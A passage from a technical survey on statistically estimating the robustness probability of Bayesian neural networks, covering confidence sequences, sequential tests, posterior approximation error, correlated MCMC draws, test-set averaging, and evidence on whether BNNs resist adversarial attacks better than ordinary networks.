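A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − γ. The user can therefore check the interval after every verdict and stop for any reason, and the current interval will still be valid.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a way to build such sequences in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Their method tests whether P_safe could equal some value m by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who bets on each verdict at odds that would be fair if P_safe were m. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) also describes the method as the accumulation of wealth in a game. If P_safe is m, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/γ is at most γ. The confidence sequence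 therefore excludes every m for which the gambler's money has reached that multiple.

A simple betting rule shows how this works. After n verdicts, k of them robust, the gambler acts as if the next network will be robust with probability r = (k + 1)/(n + 2). A robust verdict multiplies the money by r/m, and any other verdict multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − m). If the first n networks are all robust, the money has grown from 1 to

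1 / ((n + 1) · mⁿ).

With γ = 0.075, the gambler's money has to reach 1/0.075, or about 13.3, to rule out a value m of P_safe. For m = 0.8, the money is 12.3 after 26 robust verdicts and 14.8 after 27, so the 27th verdict rules out P_safe = 0.8. After 39 robust verdicts in a row, the interval is [0.851, 1], and its midpoint is within 0.075 of every value in it. A user who prefers to report the share of robust verdicts, which is 1 here, needs 92 in a row before every value in the interval is within 0.075 of that share.

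The table compares the number of networks each method needs for θ = γ = 0.075.

| Method | All networks robust | Half of them robust |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto, fixed sample | 292 | 292 |
| Clopper–Pearson, fixed sample | about 150 | about 150 |
| Algorithm 1 with Clopper–Pearson | 94 | 292 |
| Pilot of 50, then Massart | 178 | 378 |
| Confidence sequence, simple betting rule | 39 | about 480 |

The confidence sequence is the best choice when the BNN is likely to be very robust or very fragile. If P_safe could be anywhere between 0 and 1, a fixed Clopper–Pearson sample is safer because it never needs more than about 150 sampled networks. Better betting rules may narrow the gap between the two methods. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) studies how close the intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas come to the smallest possible width.

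Confidence sequences have already reduced the number of samples needed in randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and certifies robustness from how often the classifier gives the same answer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) measured how many noisy copies it takes to decide whether an input is robust within a given radius. At radius 0.5, an earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 copies on average, a confidence sequence based on betting needed 531, and a confidence sequence that divides γ among the checks needed 635. At radius 2, the averages were 4,623, 2,130 and 2,670, respectively. Each trial in smoothing is a single prediction, so the betting method saved less than a tenth of a second per input at radius 0.5. A similar reduction would save days when each trial is a verifier run of several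 minutes.

### When only a threshold matters

Sometimes the user only wants to know whether P_safe reaches a required level, such as 0.95. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, answers this without estimating P_safe precisely. The user chooses an indifference region around the level, for example from 0.92 to 0.98, in which either answer is acceptable. After s robust and f non-robust networks, the test computes how much better 0.98 explains the verdicts than 0.92:

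(0.98/0.92)^s · (0.02/0.08)^f.

The test accepts the BNN if this ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/20. By Ville's inequality, the test has at most a 5% probability of accepting a BNN whose P_safe is 0.92 or less, and at most a 5% probability of rejecting one whose P_safe is 0.98 or more. Budde and colleagues consider the test valid provided that the indifference region serves as the error bound.

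With these numbers, the test accepts after 48 robust networks in a row. Each non-robust network divides the ratio by four, and offsetting that takes about 22 more robust ones. The test rejects if three of the first 21 networks are non-robust, so it usually rejects a BNN with P_safe = 0.8 after roughly 15 verifier runs. Estimating P_safe to within 0.03 at 95% confidence would take about 1,100 runs with a fixed-size sample and a Clopper–Pearson interval. The share of robust networks when the test stops is not a good estimate of P_safe, because the test tends to stop after an unusually good or bad series.

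### Late and undecided verdicts

Sequential methods are harder to run in parallel because nobody knows in advance how many networks to verify. Jegourel and colleagues propose a distributed version in which a central server divides the remaining samples among several machines and waits for all of them to finish before it updates the target. If the server didn't wait, networks that are quick to verify would count too heavily at first. Processing the verdicts in the order in which the networks were drawn also prevents this.

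Algorithm 1 has no rule for networks that the verifier leaves undecided. The ratio test can handle them by computing the ratio twice, accepting the BNN only if the ratio reaches 20 with every undecided network counted as non-robust, and rejecting it only if the ratio falls to 1/20 with all of them counted as robust. A confidence sequence with the simple betting rule can likewise compute its lower limit with the undecided networks counted as non-robust and its upper limit with them counted as robust. Both guarantees still hold, but if too many networks stay undecided, the test may never reach an answer and the interval may never become narrow enough for sampling to stop.

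## Which distribution the samples come from

The error bound on the estimate holds only for the distribution that the weights are sampled from. Cardelli and colleagues allow sampling from either the exact posterior or an approximation q, with the same sample sizes for both. If 292 networks are sampled from q and verified, the estimate is within 0.075 of the robustness probability under q, at the stated confidence level, but this bound does not extend to the robustness probability under the exact posterior.

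If a system draws its weights from q whenever it makes a prediction, then P_safe under q is the right number for that system, however poorly q approximates the exact posterior. But interpreting P_safe as the probability that the network is robust, given the prior and the training data, requires q to be close to the posterior.

### How far apart the two probabilities can be

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. P_safe is the probability of one particular set, the set H of safe weights, so

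| P_safe under q − P_safe under the posterior | ≤ d.

No smaller bound holds in general, because H may be the set on which the two distributions differ most. For example, suppose the BNN with three possible networks has posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and q gives them 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Then d is 0.2. If only the first network is robust, P_safe is 0.5 under the posterior and 0.7 under q. If only the second is robust, P_safe is 0.3 under both. An estimate based on draws from q can therefore differ from the posterior's value by up to θ + d, which is 0.275 here for θ = 0.075. Drawing more samples reduces only θ.

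For a real BNN, d is usually unknown. It is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence that variational inference tries to minimise, but this bound can't be calculated either. Training actually minimises KL − ln p(D), and p(D) is the integral that nobody can compute. We can therefore tell that KL has fallen during training, but not how large it still is.

Knowing d would rarely help, because in a large network it is close to 1 even if q is nearly right. Suppose the posterior and q are both independent Gaussians with the same means, but q's standard deviations are 1% too small for each of four million weights. If each weight's distance from its mean is measured in posterior standard deviations, the average squared distance across the weights is about 1 for a draw from the posterior and 0.98 for a draw from q, with random fluctuations of only 0.0007. A threshold of 0.99 therefore separates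 the two kinds of draws almost perfectly, which means d is very close to 1. Yet P_safe is probably about the same under both, since such a small change would make few networks gain or lose their robustness.

For some methods d is exactly 1. Under dropout, q puts all its probability on a finite number of weight vectors, and a posterior with a density gives any finite set probability zero. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that builds each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Every matrix it draws therefore has low rank, and the set of low-rank matrices also has probability zero under any distribution with a density. When d is 1, the bound allows any difference between 0 and 1, so a user who wants to know more has to look at how q differs from the posterior.

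### Approximations that are too narrow

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes from comparisons with HMC that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the posterior. The usual criticism of mean-field variational inference, which uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, is that q is too narrow. It also can't represent correlations between weights, and according to *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), its fit gets worse as these correlations get stronger.

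A linear model with two weights, f(x) = w1 · x1 + w2 · x2, shows what this does to P_safe. Suppose that under the posterior both weights have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field q then has the right means, but a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for each weight. Under q, the sum w1 + w2 and the difference w1 − w2 both have variance 0.38. Under the posterior the sum has variance 3.8 and the difference 0.2. Let an output be acceptable if it is at most 1.1, and let s run from 0.9 to 1.1 in two different input regions:

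| Input region T | Safe if | P_safe under the posterior | P_safe under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| all points (s, s) | w1 + w2 ≤ 1 | 0.696 | 0.948 |
| all points (s, −s) | w1 − w2 ≤ 1 | 0.987 | 0.948 |

The same q makes the model look much too robust in one region and not robust enough in the other.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this pattern is general in linear regression with the usual equal-variance prior. Mean-field predictions vary too little on average over all input directions, but too much on average over the training inputs. In the example, the training inputs lie mainly along the line (s, −s), so w1 − w2 has a small posterior variance but too large a variance under q. In an extreme case with 1,024 weights and all training inputs on one line, the mean-field predictions along that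 line were almost as uncertain as before training.

Some practitioners narrow q further because the predictions often improve. In the example, multiplying the variances of q by 0.53 would correct P_safe for the points (s, −s) but raise the value for the points (s, s) to 0.987, even further from the true 0.696. In a robustness check, T usually surrounds an image that resembles the training data, but it also contains changes in directions that no training image shows. An estimate based on a mean-field q could therefore be too high or too low.

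There is less evidence about actual BNNs. Odgers and colleagues fitted two to the same sine curve and found that the one with 512 units per layer was far less certain near the data than the one with 16, a result they call preliminary. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) is more favorable to mean-field inference. Its comparisons with HMC samples from small networks indicate that, after two hidden layers, independent Gaussians fit a peak of the posterior about as well as correlated ones.

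If q fits only one peak of the posterior, it leaves out the others, however good the fit. Fisher and Marzouk restricted the inner weights of two-layer networks to 200,000 fixed candidates, which let them compute the distribution of predictions exactly. This distribution had several distinct peaks for many network sizes. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable peaks, and 95% of the networks around one are robust but only 60% around the other. P_safe is then 0.775, but a q that covers only one peak gives 0.95 or 0.6.

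Dropout has both weaknesses, too little variance and only one peak, according to *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026). In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted curves to data with a gap in the middle. A BNN sampled with a variant of HMC became less certain inside the gap, as did a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for curves, but the dropout network's uncertainty stayed nearly constant. Combining dropout networks trained from different random seeds brought the result closer to those of the BNN and the Gaussian process. The dropout network used ReLU units and the BNN used smooth ones, which may explain part of the difference. If dropout's q is too narrow, its sampled networks agree too often, and P_safe moves towards 0 or 1. Cardelli and colleagues suspect this of their own dropout networks.

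### Correlated draws

HMC has its own errors, which Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) divide into three parts in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*. The chain may not have reached its long-run distribution yet, the finite step size may distort that distribution, and the number of draws is finite. More verdicts reduce only the last error. The other two make the chain sample from something other than the posterior, so they count towards d. HMC's accept-or-reject step removes the distortion caused by the step size, but Sommer and colleagues omit it to save time and keep the step size small instead.

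Successive draws are also correlated, because each path starts where the previous one ended. Let ρ_k be the correlation between two verdicts that are k draws apart. In a long chain, these correlations multiply the variance of p̂ by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), compared with independent draws. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate. If ρ_k = 0.9^k, the correlations add up to 9 and the factor is 19, so 292 draws have an effective sample size of about 15. Sommer and colleagues mention that earlier work with a widely used variant of HMC had effective sample sizes of around 10% of the draws.

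Ignoring the correlation can lead to badly wrong conclusions. For example, suppose a chain keeps its current weights with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise draws new ones from q. If P_safe is 0.8, the probability that 59 draws in a row are all robust is 0.8 · 0.98^58, or about 25%, compared with about two in a million for independent draws. The rule that 59 passes out of 59 support a lower limit of 0.95 would therefore give a false limit in about a quarter of such experiments.

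The correlation between successive draws depends on the length of the path simulated before the momentum is redrawn. For a Gaussian with standard deviation α, a path of length τ gives a correlation of cos(τ/α). In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) recommend τ = πα/2, with the prior's standard deviation as α, because the cosine is then zero. On their networks, such paths required tens of thousands of gradient evaluations per draw. Cardelli and colleagues used five steps of 0.01, a path of length 0.05. The prior on their fully connected layers had a standard deviation of 1, so the recommended length would have been 1.57. For a weight about which the data give no information, even the first and last of 292 such draws would have a correlation of about 0.69.

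Correlation between successive draws fades faster for weights that the data determine more closely, so the verdicts may have been less dependent than this. But Cardelli and colleagues apply the bounds for independent samples to all three inference methods without discussing correlation. If they verified successive HMC draws, the error bound of 0.075 is unproven for those results.

The effective sample size is difficult to estimate from the verdicts. If every verdict is "robust", there is no variation from which to compute a correlation. A chain that has never left one valley can also show no sign of a problem. Comparing several chains helps. Izmailov and colleagues did this with a statistic that is close to 1 if each chain varies about as much as all the chains pooled. For an image classifier, it was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, although it was very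 large for some of the weights. The agreement on test images is encouraging, but a robustness verdict depends on the worst point of T, where the chains may agree less.

### A Hoeffding inequality for Markov chains

Dividing by a factor estimated from the data does not give a guarantee. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2021), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, proved a bound that does. It applies to Markov chains, in which the next draw depends only on the current one, as in HMC. Let λ be the largest correlation that any function of the weights can have between one draw and the next, or 0 if that is negative. For yes-or-no verdicts, the theorem gives

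Prob(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nθ² · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

The published theorem covers errors in one direction, and the 2 in front accounts for both. With λ = 0 this is the Okamoto bound. Otherwise the required number of draws is

n ≥ (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) · ln(2/γ)/(2θ²).

For λ = 0.9, the first factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19. With θ = γ = 0.075, the required number of draws rises from 292 to 5,546. At five minutes per network, verifying them one after another would take 19 days instead of one. Fan and colleagues show that no smaller factor works for all chains. Their example is a chain like the one above, which either keeps its old value or draws a new one.

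The theorem requires λ to be below 1, the property to be the same for every draw, and the chain to start in its long-run distribution. Fan and colleagues also prove versions for a chain that starts elsewhere and discards an initial burn-in. One of these doubles the required n and gives the bound an additional constant, which approaches 1 as the burn-in gets longer. These versions still don't cover a chain that starts from one fixed weight vector.

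The greater obstacle is that nobody knows λ for a real BNN. The correlation between successive verdicts gives only a lower limit, because λ is the maximum such correlation over all functions of the weights. One such function indicates which valley the chain is in. If two valleys are equally probable and the chain switches between them once in 10,000 steps on average, λ is at least 0.9998. At that value, the factor is about 10,000 and the bound requires 2.9 million draws. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) weakens the conditions on the chain, but a user still has to know something about how quickly it converges.

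If drawing a network takes much less time than verifying it, it makes sense to verify only some of the draws. With λ = 0.9, draws that are 20 steps apart have a correlation of at most 0.9^20, or about 0.12, provided that no function has a correlation below −0.9 between successive draws. Verifying every 20th draw reduces the factor from 19 to 1.28, so 373 verifier runs are enough, spread over 7,460 steps of the chain.

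Running many separate chains and verifying only the last draw of each avoids the problem. If the chains start independently and run for the same number of steps, these draws are independent, and every method for independent samples applies even if λ is unknown. The estimate then describes the distribution that a chain has reached by its last step. But each chain needs its own burn-in. Sommer and colleagues use 50,000 steps to prepare a chain, and at that length 292 chains would need 14.6 million steps of burn-in.

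### Stored weights and ensembles

A BNN trained with HMC is often stored as a list of M weight vectors, and its predictions are averages over exactly these. The list is then the model, and q gives each entry probability 1/M. Verifying all M networks therefore gives P_safe exactly, even if the sampler's draws were correlated. If 94 of 100 stored networks are robust, P_safe is 0.94, with no sampling error and so no need for a confidence interval. If the verifier leaves some networks undecided, the result is a range for P_safe, also without sampling error.

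The same 94 verdicts give a less precise estimate for the distribution the list was drawn from. If the 100 networks are independent draws from that distribution, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that a new draw gets the same verdict is [0.874, 0.978]. This interval is the relevant one if the user plans to replace the list with new draws.

If a list of networks is too long to verify completely, a random sample of it can be verified instead. Picking entries with replacement gives independent draws from the list, even if the list came from a single correlated chain. Picking without replacement requires fewer checks. For a list of 100 networks, 39 passes out of 39 are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95 are robust, while independent draws require 59 out of 59.

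The table compares the number of verifier runs for θ = γ = 0.075.

| Networks to verify | Verifier runs | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from q | 292 | P_safe under q |
| Every draw of one chain with λ = 0.9 | 5,546 | P_safe under the chain's long-run distribution |
| Every 20th draw of that chain | 373 | P_safe under the chain's long-run distribution |
| All of a stored list of 100 | 100 | P_safe of the list, exactly |

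A deep ensemble is also a stored list of networks. People build one by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights, then average the networks' predictions. With five members, P_safe can only be a multiple of 0.2, and five verifier runs determine it.

The members are independent draws from the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces. If four of the five are robust, the Clopper–Pearson interval [0.284, 0.995] is valid for the share of robust networks among all those the procedure could produce. But the members are not draws from the posterior, because training moves toward a minimum of the loss, whereas posterior draws spread out around it, and in high dimensions hardly any of them lie near the minimum. This is why Sommer and colleagues use trained networks only as starting points for their chains. In addition, how often training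 reaches the region around a given minimum need not match that region's posterior probability.

An ensemble can still predict much as the posterior would. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), sufficiently large ensembles did at least as well on data similar to the training data as ensembles in which each member had its own approximate posterior. Hofman and colleagues found ensembles clearly better than a single network at recognising images unlike the training data. These studies all compare predictions at given inputs. Two sets of networks can make similar predictions at those inputs and still differ in how many members have a counterexample somewhere in T, so good predictions do not justify treating an ensemble's P_safe as the posterior's.

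## Measured robustness, for single inputs and for test sets

Cardelli and colleagues applied their method to BNNs trained with HMC, variational inference and dropout, and their results show how much the choice of q matters.

### Digits and traffic signs

They ran the verifier for two randomly chosen images on their network with 512 hidden units, which distinguishes ones from sevens. In each image, only the pixels of one marked feature could change, each within an interval of width ε. They then estimated the softmax version of the property for many combinations of ε and δ, the largest acceptable change in the class probabilities.

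The robustness probability fell as ε grew or δ shrank, because both changes make the property harder to satisfy. With HMC it fell gradually, and with variational inference the changes were also smooth but smaller. With dropout it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, so nearly all the sampled networks passed or failed together. The three BNNs had similar accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. But the evidence comes from only two images and one small feature in each.

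The larger experiments used attacks, so they do not prove that any network is robust. Cardelli and colleagues took 50 test images of all ten digits and estimated the label version of the property. Many of the dropout estimates were again near 0 or 1. The variational inference estimates showed the same tendency more weakly, while the HMC estimates clustered around their mean. Weak attacks consistently failed against the dropout networks, but the HMC networks were more robust to strong attacks.

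Some of the intermediate HMC values may come from the random labels in this version of the property. These labels can cause violations even if no pixel changes. The HMC network for digits was only about 87% accurate, so this effect could be considerable.

For traffic signs, Cardelli and colleagues used a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights and two of the classes in a German data set. HMC had the highest robustness in every test but was sometimes less accurate than the other two methods. The same trade-off appeared for digits. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that someone who cares only about ordinary inputs would choose dropout for its accuracy, while someone making risky decisions might prefer HMC. The traffic sign networks were much less robust than the digit networks. They attribute this to the convolutional architecture, but the images also differed, so the experiment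 can't separate the two causes.

An estimate took 120 seconds per image on average. The stopping rule requires roughly 94 to 292 sampled networks for each estimate, so checking each network took about a second or less. Sampling can stop early when the estimate is near 0 or 1, which gives dropout a practical advantage.

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* later applied both measures to a breast cancer data set, again using an attack, FGSM. It classed the label results as safe if the estimated violation probability was 0, unsafe if it was 1, and partially safe if it was in between. A safe result means only that a single gradient step fooled none of the sampled networks. One of the paper's BNNs had a high share of safe results but was more sensitive to small perturbations under the softmax measure.

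### The gap between attacks and proofs

Wicker (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, checked sampled networks with PGD and interval bounds. The BNNs had one hidden layer of 50 units and solved small regression problems, such as predicting the resistance of a yacht's hull from its shape. Each input value could change by up to 1% of its range, and the output could differ from the BNN's mean prediction by at most 5% of the output's range. The table gives averages over 250 test inputs per data set, with θ = γ = 0.1 for each input.

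| Data set | Networks that PGD failed to break | Networks proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht (hull resistance) | 0.995 | 0.883 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | over 0.95 | 0.471 |
| Naval (ship propulsion) | 0 | 0 |

Apart from sampling error, the true average lies between the two columns. This range is informative for Yacht, and for Naval the attack result alone is conclusive. For Kin8nm, the average could be anywhere from about one half to nearly 1. Interval bounds are the crudest proof method, so a better verifier would probably narrow this range. From the attack results alone, Yacht and Kin8nm would look almost equally robust.

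### One network is a poor guide to the others

Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers from different random seeds, and the share of the 100 test images that the verifier could prove robust varied widely among them. The average share was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 (standard deviation 22.3 percentage points), 54.3% at ε = 0.007 (28.9 points) and 22.3% at ε = 0.008 (20.5 points).

They repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, where the task is to detect frost. The standard deviations were smaller, between 4.9 and 11.8 points, but still large compared with the gains that researchers report, which could therefore come from the choice of random seed. Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers on improving certified robustness, whose largest gains ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of them gave a confidence interval.

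Choosing the best of the ten networks does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but fell as low as 0.31 for the Mars images. A proof for one network remains valid for the images it covers, however the network was chosen, but it may be a poor guide to that network's robustness on new images.

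The digit results also imply that a network's verdicts on different images depend strongly on each other, with some networks robust on almost all images and others on almost none. If each network's 100 verdicts were independent, its share of certified images would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.543 · 0.457/100), or 5 points. The observed variance is about 34 times the maximum under independence, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.33 between a network's verdicts on two images.

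Verifying more images would therefore barely help someone who has only one network. Even with unlimited images, the standard deviation would still be about 29 points. Averaging over ten networks reduces it to 9 points, and over a hundred to 3. These networks are not posterior draws, but if a BNN's draws varied this much, even a rough average would require many draws.

### Averaging over a test set

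To summarize robustness over a test set of m inputs in one number, let A(w) be the share of inputs on which the network with weights w is robust. The mean of A(w) over q equals the average of P_safe over the m inputs, so the average of A(w) over n networks sampled from q is an unbiased estimate of that average.

If the user verifies the same n networks on each of m inputs, the result is n·m verdicts but only n independent trials. Each trial is one draw of w, and its outcome is A(w), a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality covers such numbers as well as yes-or-no verdicts, so the usual formula applies with n as the number of trials. For θ = γ = 0.075, the formula gives 292 networks, regardless of the number of inputs.

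If someone verifies 292 networks on 50 images and treats the 14,600 verdicts as independent, the formula gives an error bound of 0.011 instead of 0.075. In the worst case, each network is robust on either all the images or none of them, so testing 50 images provides no more information about the average than testing one. With a correlation of 0.33, as in the digit example, the 14,600 verdicts provide about as much information as 850 independent ones.

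The dependence disappears if every verifier run uses a new network. Six new networks for each of the 50 images give 300 independent verdicts, enough for an error bound of 0.075 on the average. With variational inference or dropout, drawing a network takes almost no computation compared with verifying it, so this plan needs about a fiftieth of the work, but it gives hardly any information about individual images. Wicker points out that test inputs can be processed in parallel because they are independent, but the verdicts are independent only if each input has its own sampled networks.

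A guarantee for each image separately is weaker than it may appear. If each of 50 estimates can miss by more than θ with probability 0.075, the formula allows almost four misses on average. To make all 50 estimates hold at once, one can use the union bound, which limits the probability of at least one miss to the sum of the individual probabilities. Each image then gets a failure probability of 0.075/50 = 0.0015, and the number of networks becomes

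n ≥ ln(2/0.0015) / (2 · 0.075²) ≈ 639.6,

so 640 draws are enough. The union bound does not require independence, so the same 640 networks can serve for every image. For 10,000 images, n rises only to 1,111, although each network then needs 10,000 verifier runs.

| Guarantee for 50 images, θ = γ = 0.075 | Networks | Verifier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average, same networks for all images | 292 | 14,600 |
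| Average, six new networks per image | 300 | 300 |
| Every image at once, same networks | 640 | 32,000 |

These guarantees apply only to the 50 chosen images. If the images are a random sample and the user wants the average over the population they came from, the choice of images adds its own error. By the same inequality, 50 images determine that average only to within 0.18, even if P_safe is known exactly for each image. If only the population average matters, it is better to draw a new image and a new network for every run, and 292 runs then give an error bound of 0.075.

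An average can also hide differences between images. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the images are safe with every network, or that every image is safe with half the networks. Dropout produced something close to the first case for Cardelli and colleagues. In that case, a user could identify the fragile images and treat them with care. Wicker split the results for one digit BNN by class and found that nines were especially vulnerable to attack, and that interval bounds could not prove robustness for any of them.

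### Driving controllers

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of sampling to test BNNs that steer a simulated car from camera images. They estimated two probabilities, neither of which required a verifier.

One measure is the probability that the car stays safe for a whole drive. Each trial is a simulated drive that succeeds if the car stays inside a set of safe states at every step. The randomness comes from the simulated world, including the weather. The weights add no randomness because the controller always takes the steering angle with the highest average probability, so this estimate evaluates the averaged decision.

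The other probability measures the controller's confidence at a given moment. Each trial samples a set of weights and succeeds if the resulting network's steering angle for the current image is close to the controller's decision. This probability is P_safe for a region T that contains just that image, so each trial requires only an ordinary prediction.

For the safety estimate, the car had to enter a roundabout and take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. The training data came only from clear weather at noon, but the tests included other conditions. The estimated probability of a safe drive was 0.766 with HMC and 0.91 with variational inference, each within 0.05. Dropout was the only method with a perfect result in the training conditions. It scored 0.87 over all conditions without rain and 0.58 once rain was included. If a third of the drives were in rain and all of these failed,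 the average would fall from 0.87 to 0.58, so the overall figure depends heavily on how often it rains in the test.

HMC was the most robust method under strong attacks in the experiments of Cardelli and colleagues, but here it did worse than variational inference. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to HMC's wide variance, which caused more drives to leave the boundaries. The two rankings are compatible because resisting a worst-case change to one image is a different task from driving well in unfamiliar weather. The comparison is also limited because only the last layers of the driving networks were random.

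In another test, a stationary car blocked the road 40 metres ahead. If the sampled networks are evenly split between swerving left and swerving right, their average steering angle points straight at the obstacle, even though each network would avoid it. Michelmore and colleagues used the confidence estimate to detect such situations. The car slowed down and alerted the driver if fewer than 70% of the sampled networks agreed with the decision, and it braked and handed over control below 60%. It also slowed down if another measure of disagreement was high. In unfamiliar conditions, these responses raised the safety of the controller trained with variational inference from 0.00 to 0.90, each to within 0.05. In the conditions it was trained for, the car never asked the driver to take over.

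### Whether BNNs resist attacks better than ordinary networks

Cardelli and colleagues compared BNNs only with each other. The claim that BNNs are more robust than ordinary networks is mostly about the averaged prediction. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) provides the main theoretical support for that claim.

The argument assumes that real images fill only a thin surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on this surface. The loss then doesn't change along the surface, so its gradient must be perpendicular to it. For every network with such a gradient, there is another that gives the same outputs on the surface but has the opposite gradient. Both fit the data equally well, so with an uninformative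 prior they should get the same posterior weight. The gradients then cancel when averaged over the posterior, and a gradient-based attack on the BNN has no direction to follow.

Because of this cancellation, P_safe can be 0 even when the BNN's decision is robust. Suppose the input x₂ is always 0 in the data, and a BNN consists of two equally likely networks that give the correct class a lead of 2 + 30x₂ and 2 − 30x₂. If an attacker can move x₂ by 0.1 either way, each network's lead falls to −1 at one end, so both networks are fragile and P_safe is 0. But at either end, the two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.27, which average 0.63, so the BNN's decision stays correct.

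For the gradients to cancel, opposite partners must also have matching probabilities, so showing that every network has a partner is not enough. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the data manifold is a flat subspace. They state that the result holds even if every sampled network is vulnerable, so it gives no reason to expect a high P_safe. The result also concerns the gradient at points on the data manifold, whereas PGD often starts from a random point of T, which usually lies off the manifold.

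Carbone and colleagues also tested finite BNNs and found that the average gradient shrank towards zero as they averaged over more networks, while the gradients of single networks stayed far from zero. FGSM and PGD attacks hardly reduced the accuracy of the averaged prediction on digits. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the code, corrected several errors and repeated the tests. The table shows the percentage of attacked digits that the BNN still classified correctly.

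| Inference method | FGSM, original | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 11.6 | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.5 | 93.8 | 0.1 |

One error was numerical. When a network's scores were very large, the computer rounded the gradient to exactly zero, so the attack left the image unchanged. This fits the original HMC results under attack, which are about the same as the BNN's accuracy of 95.9% on unaltered images. It also fits the original finding that random pixel changes reduced the HMC accuracy to 85%, more than either attack did, which should not happen if the gradient attacks were working.

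The code also applied the softmax twice, which flattens the differences between classes. For ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23. The attack also averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, although its target was the averaged prediction. An attack can greatly raise the average loss by making a few networks extremely wrong, but this may hardly change the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

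Feng and colleagues then trained new BNNs with HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference. On digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, PGD reduced the accuracy of an HMC-trained convolutional network from 99.3% to 0.6%. The accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture fell to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the BNNs fell to between 4.2% and 5.3% and the ordinary network to 4.7%. They found no significant difference between BNNs and ordinary networks for smaller changes either. They do not dispute the theory for the infinite limit, but real BNNs are evidently far from that limit.

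These attacks also limit how many of the sampled networks can be robust. If the averaged prediction is wrong at some point of T, the correct class has an average probability of at most 0.5 there, so at most 56% of the networks (0.5/0.9) can give it a probability above 0.9 throughout T. The limit is much weaker if the networks only have to rank the correct class first, and P_safe could still be high.

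Cardelli and colleagues suggested that the uncertainty of HMC could help flag adversarial inputs. Feng and colleagues tested this idea on a mixture of normal and attacked images by letting the BNN reject the images with the most uncertain predictions. On their scale, a perfect detector scores 87.5, a random detector scores 50, and a detector that rejects all the normal images first scores 12.5. Against an attack that also lowers the uncertainty, HMC scored 60 on images of digits, while the other methods scored between 18 and 27. On images of clothing, HMC's score fell to 41. HMC therefore kept some advantage but was not a dependable detector.

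Some evidence suggests that BNNs are more robust than ordinary networks to small perturbations. For a BNN with one hidden layer that classifies digits, Wicker used interval bounds to find the largest perturbation at which the averaged decision was provably robust. The median was 25% smaller for an ordinary network with the same architecture. The perturbation size that interval bounds can certify depends on the size of the weights as well as on actual robustness, so the BNN's prior may explain part of the difference.

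In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), attacks on a BNN that detects fake videos and images reduced its accuracy by 93.53% on average. The older view that BNNs are less sensitive to adversarial attacks than classical networks still appears in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains its BNNs against simulated attacks rather than relying on Bayesian averaging for protection. These attacks include the one that Feng and colleagues designed to lower the uncertainty.

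## Alternatives to counting samples

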